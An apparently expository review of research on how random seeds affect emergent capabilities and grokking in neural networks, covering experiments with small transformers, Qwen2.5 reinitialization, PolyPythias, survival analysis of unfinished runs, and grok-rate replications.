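In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each model size, changing only the seed, to measure how outcomes vary. They used 250 seeds per size for counting from one number up to another, and 200 for addition with the answer written backwards and hints marking each digit's position. They then tested the models on sequences longer than any in training. Counting models trained on lengths up to 30 were tested at 60, and addition models trained on lengths up to 35 were tested at 40.

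At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, with some runs handling the longer sequences and others mostly failing. When the researchers connected the scores of models that shared a seed number, some scaling curves jumped and others rose almost in a straight line. They point out that sharing a seed number doesn't meaningfully link models of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws. The two curves they feature are the most abrupt and the most linear of 250, which shows that both kinds occur but not how common they are.

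For addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size. Over the same sizes, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. With 200 seeds, the standard error of that share is at most 3.5 percentage points, so the gradual rise is unlikely to be noise.

The distribution itself changed abruptly in one case. A cluster of successful runs appeared when the addition models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. On counting, all 250 one-layer models failed at the longer length, whatever their width, although they did nearly perfectly at lengths seen in training. The bound for zero successes therefore puts the success rate below 1.2% for that design and training length, a null result that a single run could not support.

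Average accuracy alone would also be misleading for the counting task. It first fell and then rose as the models got wider, but among runs above 50% accuracy, the average improved throughout, so the dip came from a change in how often runs succeeded.

The clusters did not depend on exact-match scoring. The team rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities, and the addition runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out under this measure but still formed a separate bump at the sizes with the clearest split. The choice of loss matters because probabilities are confined between 0 and 1, which can squeeze different runs together at either end, while loss has no upper limit.

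These scores come from the end of training, after at most 30,000 steps for addition and 10,000 for counting. All the models had converged on the training lengths, but grokking shows that generalization can come long after that, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

### From toy models to Qwen2.5

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two trained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and gave the final attention layer and the output layer new random weights. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark. They repeated this with 80 different reinitializations per mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for some of the 1.5B results.

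With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 0.5B models scored close to zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached the chance level of 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or higher. A score near zero is below chance and means the model did not produce answers in the required format. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether the models relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

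The split persisted when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. For the 10% mixture, Hartigan's dip test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), though the test does not show how many peaks there are or what separates them. Loss also separated the weakest models into clusters, even though their accuracies were all near zero. The team also plotted the ordinary training loss of 80 runs and found one smooth peak, so the clusters are unlikely to reflect only runs in which training went badly overall.

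At the same 10% mixture, the 1.5B model always scored around or above chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size. But they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

Partial reinitialization is a limited substitute for full pretraining. All 80 models share the same trained layers below the reinitialized ones, so the experiment leaves out the variation that arises while those lower layers are learned. It may also exaggerate the variation from the reinitialized layers, because the researchers deliberately used too little data to restore the original model's performance. The experiment shows that real language models can fall into separate clusters under a continuous loss, but not what share of full pretraining runs at a given size would acquire a skill.

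The team trained small models from scratch on a grammar task, with 80 seeds per setup. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler wrong one (move the first auxiliary verb). When the sentence type that favours the correct rule made up 90% of the data, most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that tell the rules apart, and some scored 0%. A model that scores 0% has learned the wrong rule and applies it consistently. Three-layer models clustered around 70% and followed neither rule reliably.

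Zhao and colleagues agree with Wei's side of the emergence dispute that single models really do differ sharply and that a task can require a minimum capacity, but they deny that the size at which one series of models jumps reveals that minimum. They agree with Schaeffer's side that something changes smoothly with scale and that harsh metrics can create jumps. In their account, however, it is largely the probability of success that changes smoothly, so a better metric doesn't make a single model's outcome predictable. The evidence for this is strong for counting and addition, moderate for MMLU format-following, and absent for the skills of today's largest models, because nobody has trained those models with dozens of seeds.

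### Seed variation in full pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on complete pretraining runs. It introduced the suite that Baherwani's team used, which has ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Nine of the ten runs at each size were new, and the runs differ in both initial weights and batch composition.

Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had spikes in training loss and sudden drops in performance. If that rate holds for other runs of that size, a researcher with only one run has a one-in-five chance of studying an unusual one and no way of knowing it.

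The individual answers varied much more than the averages. From step 10,000 onwards, the runs agreed with the original seed at a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect this is because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers. Two runs with the same accuracy can therefore get different questions right, so a claim that a particular question "emerges" at some step needs evidence from more than one seed, even if the overall score is stable.

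They also looked for phases of training by fitting a model with five hidden states to statistics of the weights, such as their average size. For the 160-million-parameter runs, the timing of each state change had a standard deviation of at most 1,600 steps. At 410 million parameters, even without the two exceptional runs, the third change came at step 73,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 20,900 steps. A single run therefore gives a good estimate of the timing at 160 million parameters, but not at 410 million.

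This general stability doesn't contradict Zhao's results. The accuracy scores average over many questions, and all the models were near chance on the harder benchmarks, such as ARC Challenge, so those benchmarks can't be used to judge how reliably a difficult skill appears. The rule for finding exceptional runs can also miss a group of runs that fail together, because it only flags a run whose final accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size. If three of ten runs failed in the same way and the other seven succeeded equally well, each failed run would be only about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would flag none of them.

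### How an average hides a jump

Suppose that every run jumps instantly from score a to score a + h, but at a different step. At step t, the runs that have already jumped contribute the higher score and the others the lower one, so

average score at step t = a + h × F(t)

where F(t) is the share of runs that have jumped by step t. This is the cumulative distribution of the jump times. If those times are spread out, F is gradual, and so is the average, even though no run changed gradually.

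For example, ten runs might each jump from 1% to 81%, at steps 12,000, 21,000, 28,000, 34,000, 39,000, 45,000, 52,000, 60,000, 71,000 and 88,000.

| Step | Runs that have jumped | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 25% |
| 40,000 | 5 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 6 | 49% |
| 60,000 | 8 | 65% |
| 80,000 | 9 | 73% |
| 90,000 | 10 | 81% |

The average has a transition width of 59,000 steps, and no run ever scores close to 41%. A paper that plotted only the average could report that the skill develops gradually, but this null result for an abrupt transition would be false for all ten runs.

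If the jump times follow a normal distribution, the transition in the averaged curve is about 2.6 times as wide as their standard deviation, however narrow the individual jumps are. Averaging instantaneous jumps would produce a transition roughly 54,000 steps wide if their timing varied as much as that of the third change in the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, and about 4,000 steps wide with the spread at 160 million parameters.

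An average can't rise faster at any point than the fastest-rising curve in it, so an abrupt average shows that at least some runs changed abruptly. A gradual average can come from gradual runs or abrupt ones. Medians, however, can make a small change in the success rate look like a jump. If the share of successful runs goes from 45% to 55%, the median run goes from failure to success, so a plot of medians jumps even though the success rate rose by only 10 points.

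Psychologists recognized that averaging can hide sudden learning long before machine learning researchers did. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces objections to averaging across animals back to the 1930s and argues that it obscures how rapidly many animals go from naive to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning by the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average curve is gradual. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analyzed 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements. The smooth curve usually seen in averages fitted individuals significantly worse than separate curves joined at transition points, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Performance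 often dropped briefly at those points and then rose above its earlier level.

The remedy is to measure the transition width in each run and report the widths alongside the jump times. Some researchers instead shift the curves so that every run's jump is at step zero, and then average them. This preserves real jumps but can also create false ones, because averaging curves of pure noise aligned at their largest increases also produces a step. Anyone who aligns curves this way should do the same with simulated gradual curves and compare the results.

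### Twelve benchmarks without a sharp transition

Averaging also affects the leaderboard analysis by Sun and Wang, which found no sharp transition with model size on any of twelve benchmarks. The first half of that analysis, with 1,186 models and six benchmarks, comes from a 2024 preprint by Sun, Wang and Søgaard, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*. They fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the parameter count, with an adjustment for each architecture. They then checked whether the curve had the flat early stretch expected of an emergent ability and concluded that it did not.

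If different designs jump at different sizes, the fitted curve follows the share of designs that have already jumped, just like the average over ten runs. Differences in the amount of training data, which parameter count leaves out, spread the jumps further. The adjustment for architecture doesn't solve this because it moves a family's curve up or down without changing its shape, so it can't represent one family that jumps at 3 billion parameters and another that jumps at 30 billion.

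The method favours gradual results. A smooth curve turns a sudden step into a slope, and the models were unevenly distributed by size. A fifth had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, while only about 2% had between 35 and 80 billion, the range that includes LaMDA's jumps at 68 billion. The preprint also reports no increase on MMLU until about 1.3 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that none of the six curves has a flat stage.

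The 1,186 models are also not independent. Fine-tuned versions of other models make up 63% of them, and 54% have the Llama architecture. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) traced 770 models on the same leaderboard to 211 base models. At that ratio, 1,186 entries would represent about 325 separate pretraining runs, so p-values calculated as if every entry were a new observation are too small.

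The larger analysis, of 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks, used the same kind of curve. According to Berti and colleagues, gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. Sun and Wang call the overall pattern "gradual emergent abilities", which reasonably describes the population of open models. A simple way to test whether the method can detect jumps in single designs would be to keep the real parameter counts, replace the scores with artificial ones in which every base model jumps at its own threshold, and rerun the analysis.

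### Runs that end before anything happens

A model that hasn't learned a skill when its run stops at step 65,000 might still have learned it with more training. Its transition time is right-censored, which means that researchers know only that it is later than step 65,000. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) notes that near the boundary between setups that grok and setups that don't, chance can determine whether a model makes the transition before training ends.

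Researchers who time computer programs have the same problem when they stop a program early. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, handles it with a survival curve, which gives the estimated share of runs in which the event has not yet happened. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together one factor for each time at which an event occurs:

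S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t

Here d is the number of runs with an event at that time, and n is the number still under observation just before it. A censored run counts toward n until it stops.

Suppose that a machine fails at step 30,000 and ends two of the same ten runs, which would have jumped at steps 39,000 and 71,000. The other eight stop at step 65,000, so the run that would have jumped at step 88,000 is also censored.

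| Step of the jump | Runs under observation | Factor | Estimated share without the skill | True share among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% | 90% |
| 21,000 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% | 80% |
| 28,000 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% | 70% |
| 34,000 | 5 | 4/5 | 56% | 60% |
| 45,000 | 4 | 3/4 | 42% | 40% |
| 52,000 | 3 | 2/3 | 28% | 30% |
| 60,000 | 2 | 1/2 | 14% | 20% |

The estimate stays close to the truth although three of the ten jump times are missing. If the team had dropped the unfinished runs, its average jump time would have been 36,000 steps, but the true average is 45,000. Runs that jump late are the most likely to be unfinished, so dropping them makes a skill seem to arrive earlier and more reliably than it does.

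The true average can't be recovered from these data, because nobody knows when the last run would have jumped. Researchers can instead estimate the restricted mean, which is the average number of steps without the skill up to a fixed limit and equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. In this example, the estimate up to step 65,000 is 41,900, and the true value is 42,100. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports a restricted mean up to 50,000 epochs, along with the average for successful runs and the number of successes. It counts every run that never crossed the accuracy threshold as 50,000, which works only if every unsuccessful run was trained to the limit.

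This analysis assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to when the skill would have appeared. That is usually true when a machine fails, but if a researcher stops runs because they look hopeless, the survival curve will be too optimistic about how many runs learn the skill.

Some studies exclude runs for good reasons, but their results then apply only to the runs that remain. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) estimated a constant that is higher in runs that grok sooner. For one architecture, it excluded 10 of 30 seeds because they fitted the theory poorly or did not grok within the budget. Excluding the slowest runs probably makes the average constant too high. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened runs for a long plateau, a concentrated transition and high final accuracy, and on one task only 24 of 508 qualified. This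 screening makes sense for an experiment on what triggers the transition. However, citing the 24 runs as evidence that the transition is abrupt would be circular, because they were selected partly for that property. An estimate of how often the transition occurs would also need to include the other 484 runs.

### What counts as a replicate

Testing 154 checkpoints from one training run on 200 questions yields 30,800 answers, but they all come from a single random seed. Adding questions or checkpoints makes the measurements of that run more precise, but it doesn't show how much the outcome would differ with another seed.

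Suppose that final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a test of 200 questions adds a standard error of 3.5 points to a score near 50%. The score of one run then estimates the design's average with a standard error of 10.6 points. Using 2,000 questions lowers this only to 10.1. Five runs, each tested on a different set of 200 questions, lower it to 4.7 with half as many questions in total.

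Clustered outcomes make the problem worse. If 30% of runs score 81% and the rest score 1%, the average is 25%, which no run scores, and the standard deviation between runs is 37 points. Comparing the share of runs that succeed is more useful. Distinguishing a share of 30% from one of 70% with 80% power takes roughly 21 runs per setup, which few pretraining studies have the budget for.

Even separate runs may not be fully independent. One experiment in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* combined five ways of splitting the data with five model seeds, for a total of 25 runs. The five runs with the same split share whatever is unusual about it. The paper therefore calculated its intervals by resampling the splits and model seeds separately, instead of treating all 25 runs as independent.

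### When there is money for only one run

Nobody can pretrain a large model ten times, which is a reason to claim less from a single run. A team with one run can report what happened and when, and leave open how often the same design would produce a different result.

A study can also start many short runs from one saved checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems before this training. When correct answers earned the reward, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Checkpoints with the same low score can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to acquiring a skill.

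The short runs also varied widely. In one experiment with random rewards, 16 runs started from a checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy. The best reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. A single run would most likely have missed the large gain. Reports of such results should include the average and the number of runs as well as the best score, because the best of 32 runs will tend to beat the best of 16 even if nothing else differs. Because the runs share their pretraining, they show only how much results can vary after that checkpoint.

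Another option is to use part of the compute budget for smaller models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that several small models are sometimes more useful for predicting performance than one large one, because seeds vary so much. Ten models with a tenth of the parameters take about as much compute to train as one full-sized model, if all are trained on the same amount of text. They can show whether outcomes cluster and how widely transition times vary, provided that the skill appears at that size. But the variation may not carry over to larger models. In PolyPythias, the runs with loss spikes were all at the largest size.

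Researchers can also test an explanation on runs that others have already trained. Besides the 50 runs in PolyPythias, they can use ten public GPT-2 runs, at 124 million and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 runs that differ in their initial seeds, but its 21 intermediate checkpoints were not public when they wrote.

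## What attempts to replicate grokking show

Because retraining small networks takes little compute, researchers can report a grok rate, the fraction of runs that grok within a stated training budget. This rate can go from 0% to 100% when one training setting changes. A failed replication with different settings therefore doesn't contradict the original finding.

### The original experiment

Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022. They used tables that list the answer for every pair of inputs to an operation, such as division modulo 97. They trained each small transformer on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest. A typical network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols). Some networks took hundreds of thousands of steps to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, long after they had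 fitted the training data.

Others have reproduced grokking many times. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides two complete runs with all their checkpoints. With modulus 53 and half of the addition table for training, the network fitted the training data by epoch 93 and passed 90% accuracy on held-out pairs at epoch 1,637, which is almost 18 times as many epochs. With modulus 113 and 30% of the table, the network took about 74 times as long to generalize as to memorize.

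A run may show no grokking because the network never generalizes, or because it generalizes so early that there is no delay. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used only 20% of the table for training because networks trained on more of it generalize without the delay. A report of "no grokking" is therefore incomplete without both the training and test accuracy curves.

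### Weight decay and the training budget

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which favours solutions with small weights. Manir and Rupa varied its strength in four-layer networks without attention that learned addition modulo 97. They trained three seeds at each strength for up to 400,000 steps. The last column is the product of the first and third.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
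|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data | – |

The product is nearly constant, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) agrees with this. It shows that when the weight decay λ is very small, training first fits the data as if there were no weight decay. After a time proportional to 1/λ, the model starts to drift slowly towards smaller weights.

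The two kinds of failure in the table have different explanations. At a weight decay of 0.00001, the pattern predicts a delay of about 2.2 million steps, more than five times the budget. These three runs are right-censored, so they are no evidence that such weak decay prevents grokking. A team that stopped every run at 20,000 steps would have found no grokking at any decay strength. At 0.002, the networks could not memorize the training examples, so there was no memorization for generalization to lag behind.

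The right weight decay strength also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The networks in the table were trained using plain gradient descent with momentum. Manir and Rupa trained transformers with AdamW instead, and these grokked at every strength they tried from 0.1 to 5.0. Anyone who copies the weight decay from one study and the optimizer from another may get a null result that isn't evidence for or against either study's findings.

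Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found the same three outcomes (memorization only, grokking and collapse) in transformers with 0.82 million to 85 million parameters. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyze a simplified model that can grok without weight decay and can't reach the target accuracy with too much of it. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that tuning can lengthen or remove the delay before generalization even in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

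### How much of the table the network sees

The most detailed study of grok rates is Ootani's, from July 2026. It is a small, single-author study of one 12,000-parameter model that had already been trained briefly on English text. Its strength is the number of seeds, with at least ten in most comparisons and 300 in the largest. A run counts as grokked if its best held-out accuracy reaches 70%.

Ootani first varied coverage, the share of all possible inputs that the network sees in training. Each of these tasks has 10,000 possible inputs.

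| Task | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a+b)·(c+d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The coverage a network needs tends to rise with the number of possible answers and to depend less on the formula. But on a smaller table with 30% coverage, all ten seeds grokked with modulus 6 and none did with modulus 5, even though modulus 6 has more possible answers.

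Three seeds are too few to interpret individual entries. When Ootani ran ten seeds on (a+b)·(c+d) mod 10 with 20% coverage, three of them grokked, so the earlier null result of 0 out of 3 was uninformative.

Another experiment shows that low coverage can make a network fail on a task even when it can learn the task's parts. With 160 examples of (a·b + c·d) mod 10, or 1.6% coverage, none of the ten seeds grokked. Ootani then split the same number of examples between two separate networks, one for multiplication and one for addition. Each was trained on 80% of its own much smaller table, and with well-chosen weight decay the pair succeeded in all ten seeds. Teaching the single network the intermediate steps didn't help (again 0 of 10), so the improvement came from the extra coverage rather than the extra guidance.

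Grokking also depends on which examples are withheld from training. A follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026), withheld every sum with a particular number in a particular position. The training data then contain no information about that part of the table, so even an ideal learner has an expected accuracy of 71%, barely above the threshold for grokking. At each of three model sizes, only two or three of 12 runs grokked, compared with 12 of 12 on ordinary splits.

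### A positive control and its seed counts

Before looking for small effects on the grok rate, Ootani checked that the measurement could detect a known effect. Earlier work had found that weight decay promotes grokking up to a point and then prevents it. As expected, the grok rate on addition modulo 10 rose from 20% with no weight decay to 27% at 0.01 and 90% at 0.1, then fell to 0% at 1.0.

The 27% can't come from the ten seeds the paper gives for each setting, because ten runs can produce 20% or 30% but not 27%. The thread-count experiment, which used the same task and weight decay, had 81 successes in 300 runs with four threads, exactly 27%. Eight successes in 30 runs would also round to 27%. The paper doesn't state which count the figure comes from.

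The control doesn't depend on this figure. A difference between 2 of 10 and 9 of 10 has a p-value of about 0.006, and a difference between 9 of 10 and 0 of 10 has an even smaller one. But the control shows only that the measurement responds to very large changes. Whether it can detect a change of 5 points depends on the number of seeds.

Ootani's follow-up trained models from scratch for up to 15,000 epochs, instead of at most 1,500. The smallest model grokked in 10 of 12 runs at a weight decay of 0.01 and in all 12 at both 0.1 and 0.3. Because the rate didn't fall at the upper end, Ootani now regards the rise and fall as a property of the earlier setup. But the earlier fall occurred at 1.0, which the follow-up didn't test, so the new results aren't evidence against it. The rate at 0.01 may be higher than before simply because training ran longer. At that weight decay, a model with 50 million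 parameters grokked in only 1 of 12 runs.

### The same seed with different rounding

Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The number of processor threads affects this order. Ootani trained 300 seeds on addition modulo 10 with one thread and again with four, keeping the initial weights, the data and its order the same. Training with 16 threads gave exactly the same results as with four, so repeating a run does not in itself cause differences.

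| | Grokked with four threads | Did not grok with four threads |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked with one thread | 53 | 21 |
| Did not grok with one thread | 28 | 198 |

The outcome flipped for 49 of the 300 seeds. Held-out accuracy fell from 80% to 0% for one seed and rose from 25% to 100% for another. Yet the total number of successes barely changed, from 74 to 81.

McNemar's test is appropriate for paired outcomes like these. The 251 seeds with the same outcome both times don't help show which setting is better, so the test uses only the 49 seeds whose outcome changed. If the number of threads doesn't affect the grok rate, each change is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would happen in 39% of such experiments. A split of 17 to 32 would have been significant.

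Pairing also makes the estimate more precise because each seed is compared with itself. The difference in rates has a standard error of 2.3 points. With different seeds in the two groups, it would have been 3.6 points, and reducing it to 2.3 would have taken about 700 runs per setting.

The rate with one thread minus the rate with four threads has a 95% confidence interval of −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points. This is a supported null for an equivalence margin of 10 points but not for one of 5, and the minimum detectable effect is about 6.5 points. Ootani says the result rules out shifts of more than a few points, which slightly overstates it, given that the rate itself is only about 25%.

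The same data clearly show that a change in rounding alone can decide whether a particular network generalizes. The null result is only about whether one thread count makes grokking more likely overall.

Ootani repeated the comparison between a CPU and a GPU with 100 seeds and a weight decay of 0.1. The rates were 86% and 85%, and 19 seeds had different outcomes on the two devices. This null result is weaker because the interval for the difference runs from −7.8 to +9.8 points, and the experiment would often have missed a difference smaller than 12 points.

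The 16% and 19% flip rates mean different things because the grok rates differ, although Ootani treats them as similar. If the second run had been independent of the first, about 38% of outcomes (115 of 300) would have flipped in the thread experiment and about 25% (25 of 100) in the device experiment. The seed therefore still had a strong influence when the thread count changed, but not much when the device changed.

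Some flips may be marginal, because a single answer could move a run across the threshold. The table for addition modulo 10 has only 100 pairs, and the network trained on 80 of them, so each test had at most 20 questions. Moving the threshold to 60% or 80% gives between 45 and 62 flips for threads and between 8 and 23 for devices. The null results for the rate hold at all three thresholds.

Limited precision can also lower the grok rate. Ootani cites Prieto and colleagues (2025), who found that without regularization (weight decay or similar restraints), a network's outputs can grow so large that rounding errors wipe out the training signal. This prevents grokking until the researchers replace the output function. A null result from an unregularized network may therefore be due to a numerical failure.

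### Three stories that did not survive

In Ootani's early results, the task (a·b + c·d) mod 10 appeared impossible to learn, because no run succeeded with 8% coverage. Changing the thread count appeared to cut performance from 95% to 55%. Training on a GPU also appeared to suppress grokking, with 45% on a GPU compared with 95% on a CPU.

The paper credits multi-seed comparisons with overturning all three. This is true of the apparent thread and GPU effects, which disappeared once hundreds of paired runs were available. But the wall was already based on ten seeds, and Ootani removed it by increasing the coverage or the weight decay, not by adding seeds. The ten failures correctly showed that success was uncommon under the original conditions.

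The paper calls the 95%, 55% and 45% figures "grok rates", but it also traces each result to a single seed, and one run can't have a rate. They are probably accuracies on about 20 held-out pairs, which would explain why they are all multiples of 5%. In the paired data, changing the thread count flipped the outcome for about one seed in six, so about one in six single-seed comparisons could be misread as showing that thread count determines whether a network groks.

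### Model size and unfinished runs

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a model can be so small that it generalizes too early to grok. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table modulo a prime. The smallest models failed to learn within 5,000 epochs. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, and only even larger ones memorized the training data before generalizing.

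Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorization and generalization. They measured how long each model took to generalize on division, and how long a model of the same size took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Larger models memorize much faster, so above a certain size they memorize before they generalize, and grokking appears. Across ten primes, the sizes at which the two times were equal ranked in almost the same order as the sizes at which grokking first appeared (a correlation of 0.988), though grokking typically appeared at sizes about 32% smaller.

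If held-out accuracy hadn't reached the threshold by the end of a run, they classified the run as unresolved, not as a failure. Of 17,360 runs, 13,407 generalized after a delay, 3,583 generalized without one and 370 were unresolved. But their average times exclude unfinished runs, which makes the averages too low wherever slow runs were cut off. For memorization, this excluded 1,076 of 4,400 runs.

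Song and Ye's criterion for consistent grokking is also unusual. All ten seeds must show a delay, but a delay of one epoch is enough. Because every seed must pass, the criterion gets harder to meet as the number of seeds grows. If 90% of runs are delayed, five seeds all pass 59% of the time, but ten seeds all pass only 35% of the time. When Song and Ye used five seeds instead of ten, the classification changed for 76 of 1,736 combinations of prime and model size. At modulus 199, none of the 19 model sizes grokked consistently, but 30 of the 190 individual runs did generalize after a delay, so it would be a mistake to cite 199 as a modulus at which grokking disappears.

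Song and Ye repeated 235 runs with the same seeds on a different type of GPU, and 234 gave the same classification. This agreement rate is much higher than Ootani's 81 of 100, but most of the runs used settings where the outcome did not vary by seed. In 23 of the 24 combinations of prime and model size, every seed was delayed on both machines, so the one disagreement must have come from the remaining combination, where nine of ten seeds agreed. In a later sample, 192 of 200 runs agreed, which also supports the general reliability of the results. Neither sample shows how often hardware changes the outcome when the grok rate is near 50%.

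Details of the code can matter as much as the published settings. Song and Ye discovered that a mix-up in dimension order had disabled their models' positional encoding, which normally gives a transformer each token's position. They also measured training accuracy with dropout on, which randomly disables some units. With dropout off, memorization would have appeared 2 to 14 times as fast. Someone who reproduced the experiment from a short description would probably differ on both points, and could find a different delay without any error on either side.

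### Conflicting reports about architecture

Much of the disagreement over which networks grok comes from comparisons that change several things at once. Manir and Rupa found that four-layer networks without attention grokked in 0 of 5 runs, while two-layer networks grokked in 4 of 5. They first concluded that this depth is a "critical failure regime". With lighter weight decay, a higher learning rate and twice the width, the same four-layer design grokked in 5 of 5. The networks in the original failed runs had never fitted their training data, so those runs don't show a failure to generalize after memorizing.

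The same change of settings reversed the result of a comparison between two common activation functions, GELU and ReLU, which are the nonlinear steps between layers. Under the first settings, GELU networks never grokked, while 2 of 5 ReLU networks did. Under the second, both always grokked, and GELU networks did so more than four times as fast. Researchers who tested only the first settings would have confidently concluded that GELU hinders grokking, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the second.

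Manir and Rupa also compared transformers with networks without attention. They first estimated that the transformers' delay was 2.18 times that of the other networks. Better settings reduced this ratio to 1.11, the figure in the abstract, but the comparison they call definitive gives 1.90. They attribute the rise from 1.11 to 1.90 to poorly chosen weight decay for the transformers in the earlier comparison. This explanation is inconsistent with their data, because the transformers' average delay was 50,800 steps both before and after the adjustment. The ratio rose because the other networks' delay fell from 45,600 to 26,800 steps.

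Neither ratio is precise. In the definitive comparison, the transformers' delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps across five seeds, so the 24,000-step difference has a standard error of about 17,600. The data are compatible with no difference and with one much larger than 24,000 steps. Manir and Rupa are convincing on their main point, that architecture comparisons are unreliable unless each design gets suitable training settings. They have not established that the architectures are nearly equal or that one is twice as fast.

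### Grokking without the expected circle

Ootani's other null result is that the embeddings formed no circle. A Fourier analysis would show a circle as a strong frequency. Ootani trained 42 small networks for each of the moduli 7 and 10 and measured how concentrated the embeddings were on particular frequencies. The concentration was essentially unrelated to how well the networks generalized.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 42 networks, a test has 80% power only for correlations above about 0.4. At modulus 10, only five of the networks had grokked, and at modulus 7 only three had not. The small moduli also limit the measurement. At modulus 10 there are only five frequencies besides the constant one, so a network that used four or five circles at once, as larger networks often do, would appear to have no preferred frequency. Ootani doesn't report testing the measurement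 on embeddings known to contain a circle, which would have been a useful positive control.

Manir and Rupa did find the expected structure in wider networks with modulus 97. The five strongest of 49 frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the embeddings' Fourier energy in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention. They analyzed only one seed per network, but that is enough to show that the structure is not an artifact of one laboratory's code.

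Ootani's null result is therefore evidence only against the claim that the circle is necessary. It leaves open whether wide networks normally form one, and whether Ootani's networks perform a similar periodic calculation in later layers. Ootani found that networks that generalized had more periodic outputs, but the correct answers to modular addition are also periodic, so this shows little more than that these networks answered correctly. The null result doesn't affect theories that explain the delay by weight decay or by a race with memorization, because they don't require any particular representation.

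### Generalization that later disappears

Most grokking runs end soon after the network generalizes. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks for much longer and found that they can lose the ability to generalize. Their first network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, without weight decay. Its test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked around 1 million and fell to about 50% by 10 million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A run that ended at 1 million steps would have shown ordinary grokking.

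A small transformer on addition modulo 113 behaved similarly. Its average test accuracy was 97% in the grokked phase and 68% in the later phase. The abstract wrongly describes both declines as a collapse "back to chance". Chance is 10% for ten digits and below 1% for modulus 113, so both networks kept much of what they had learned.

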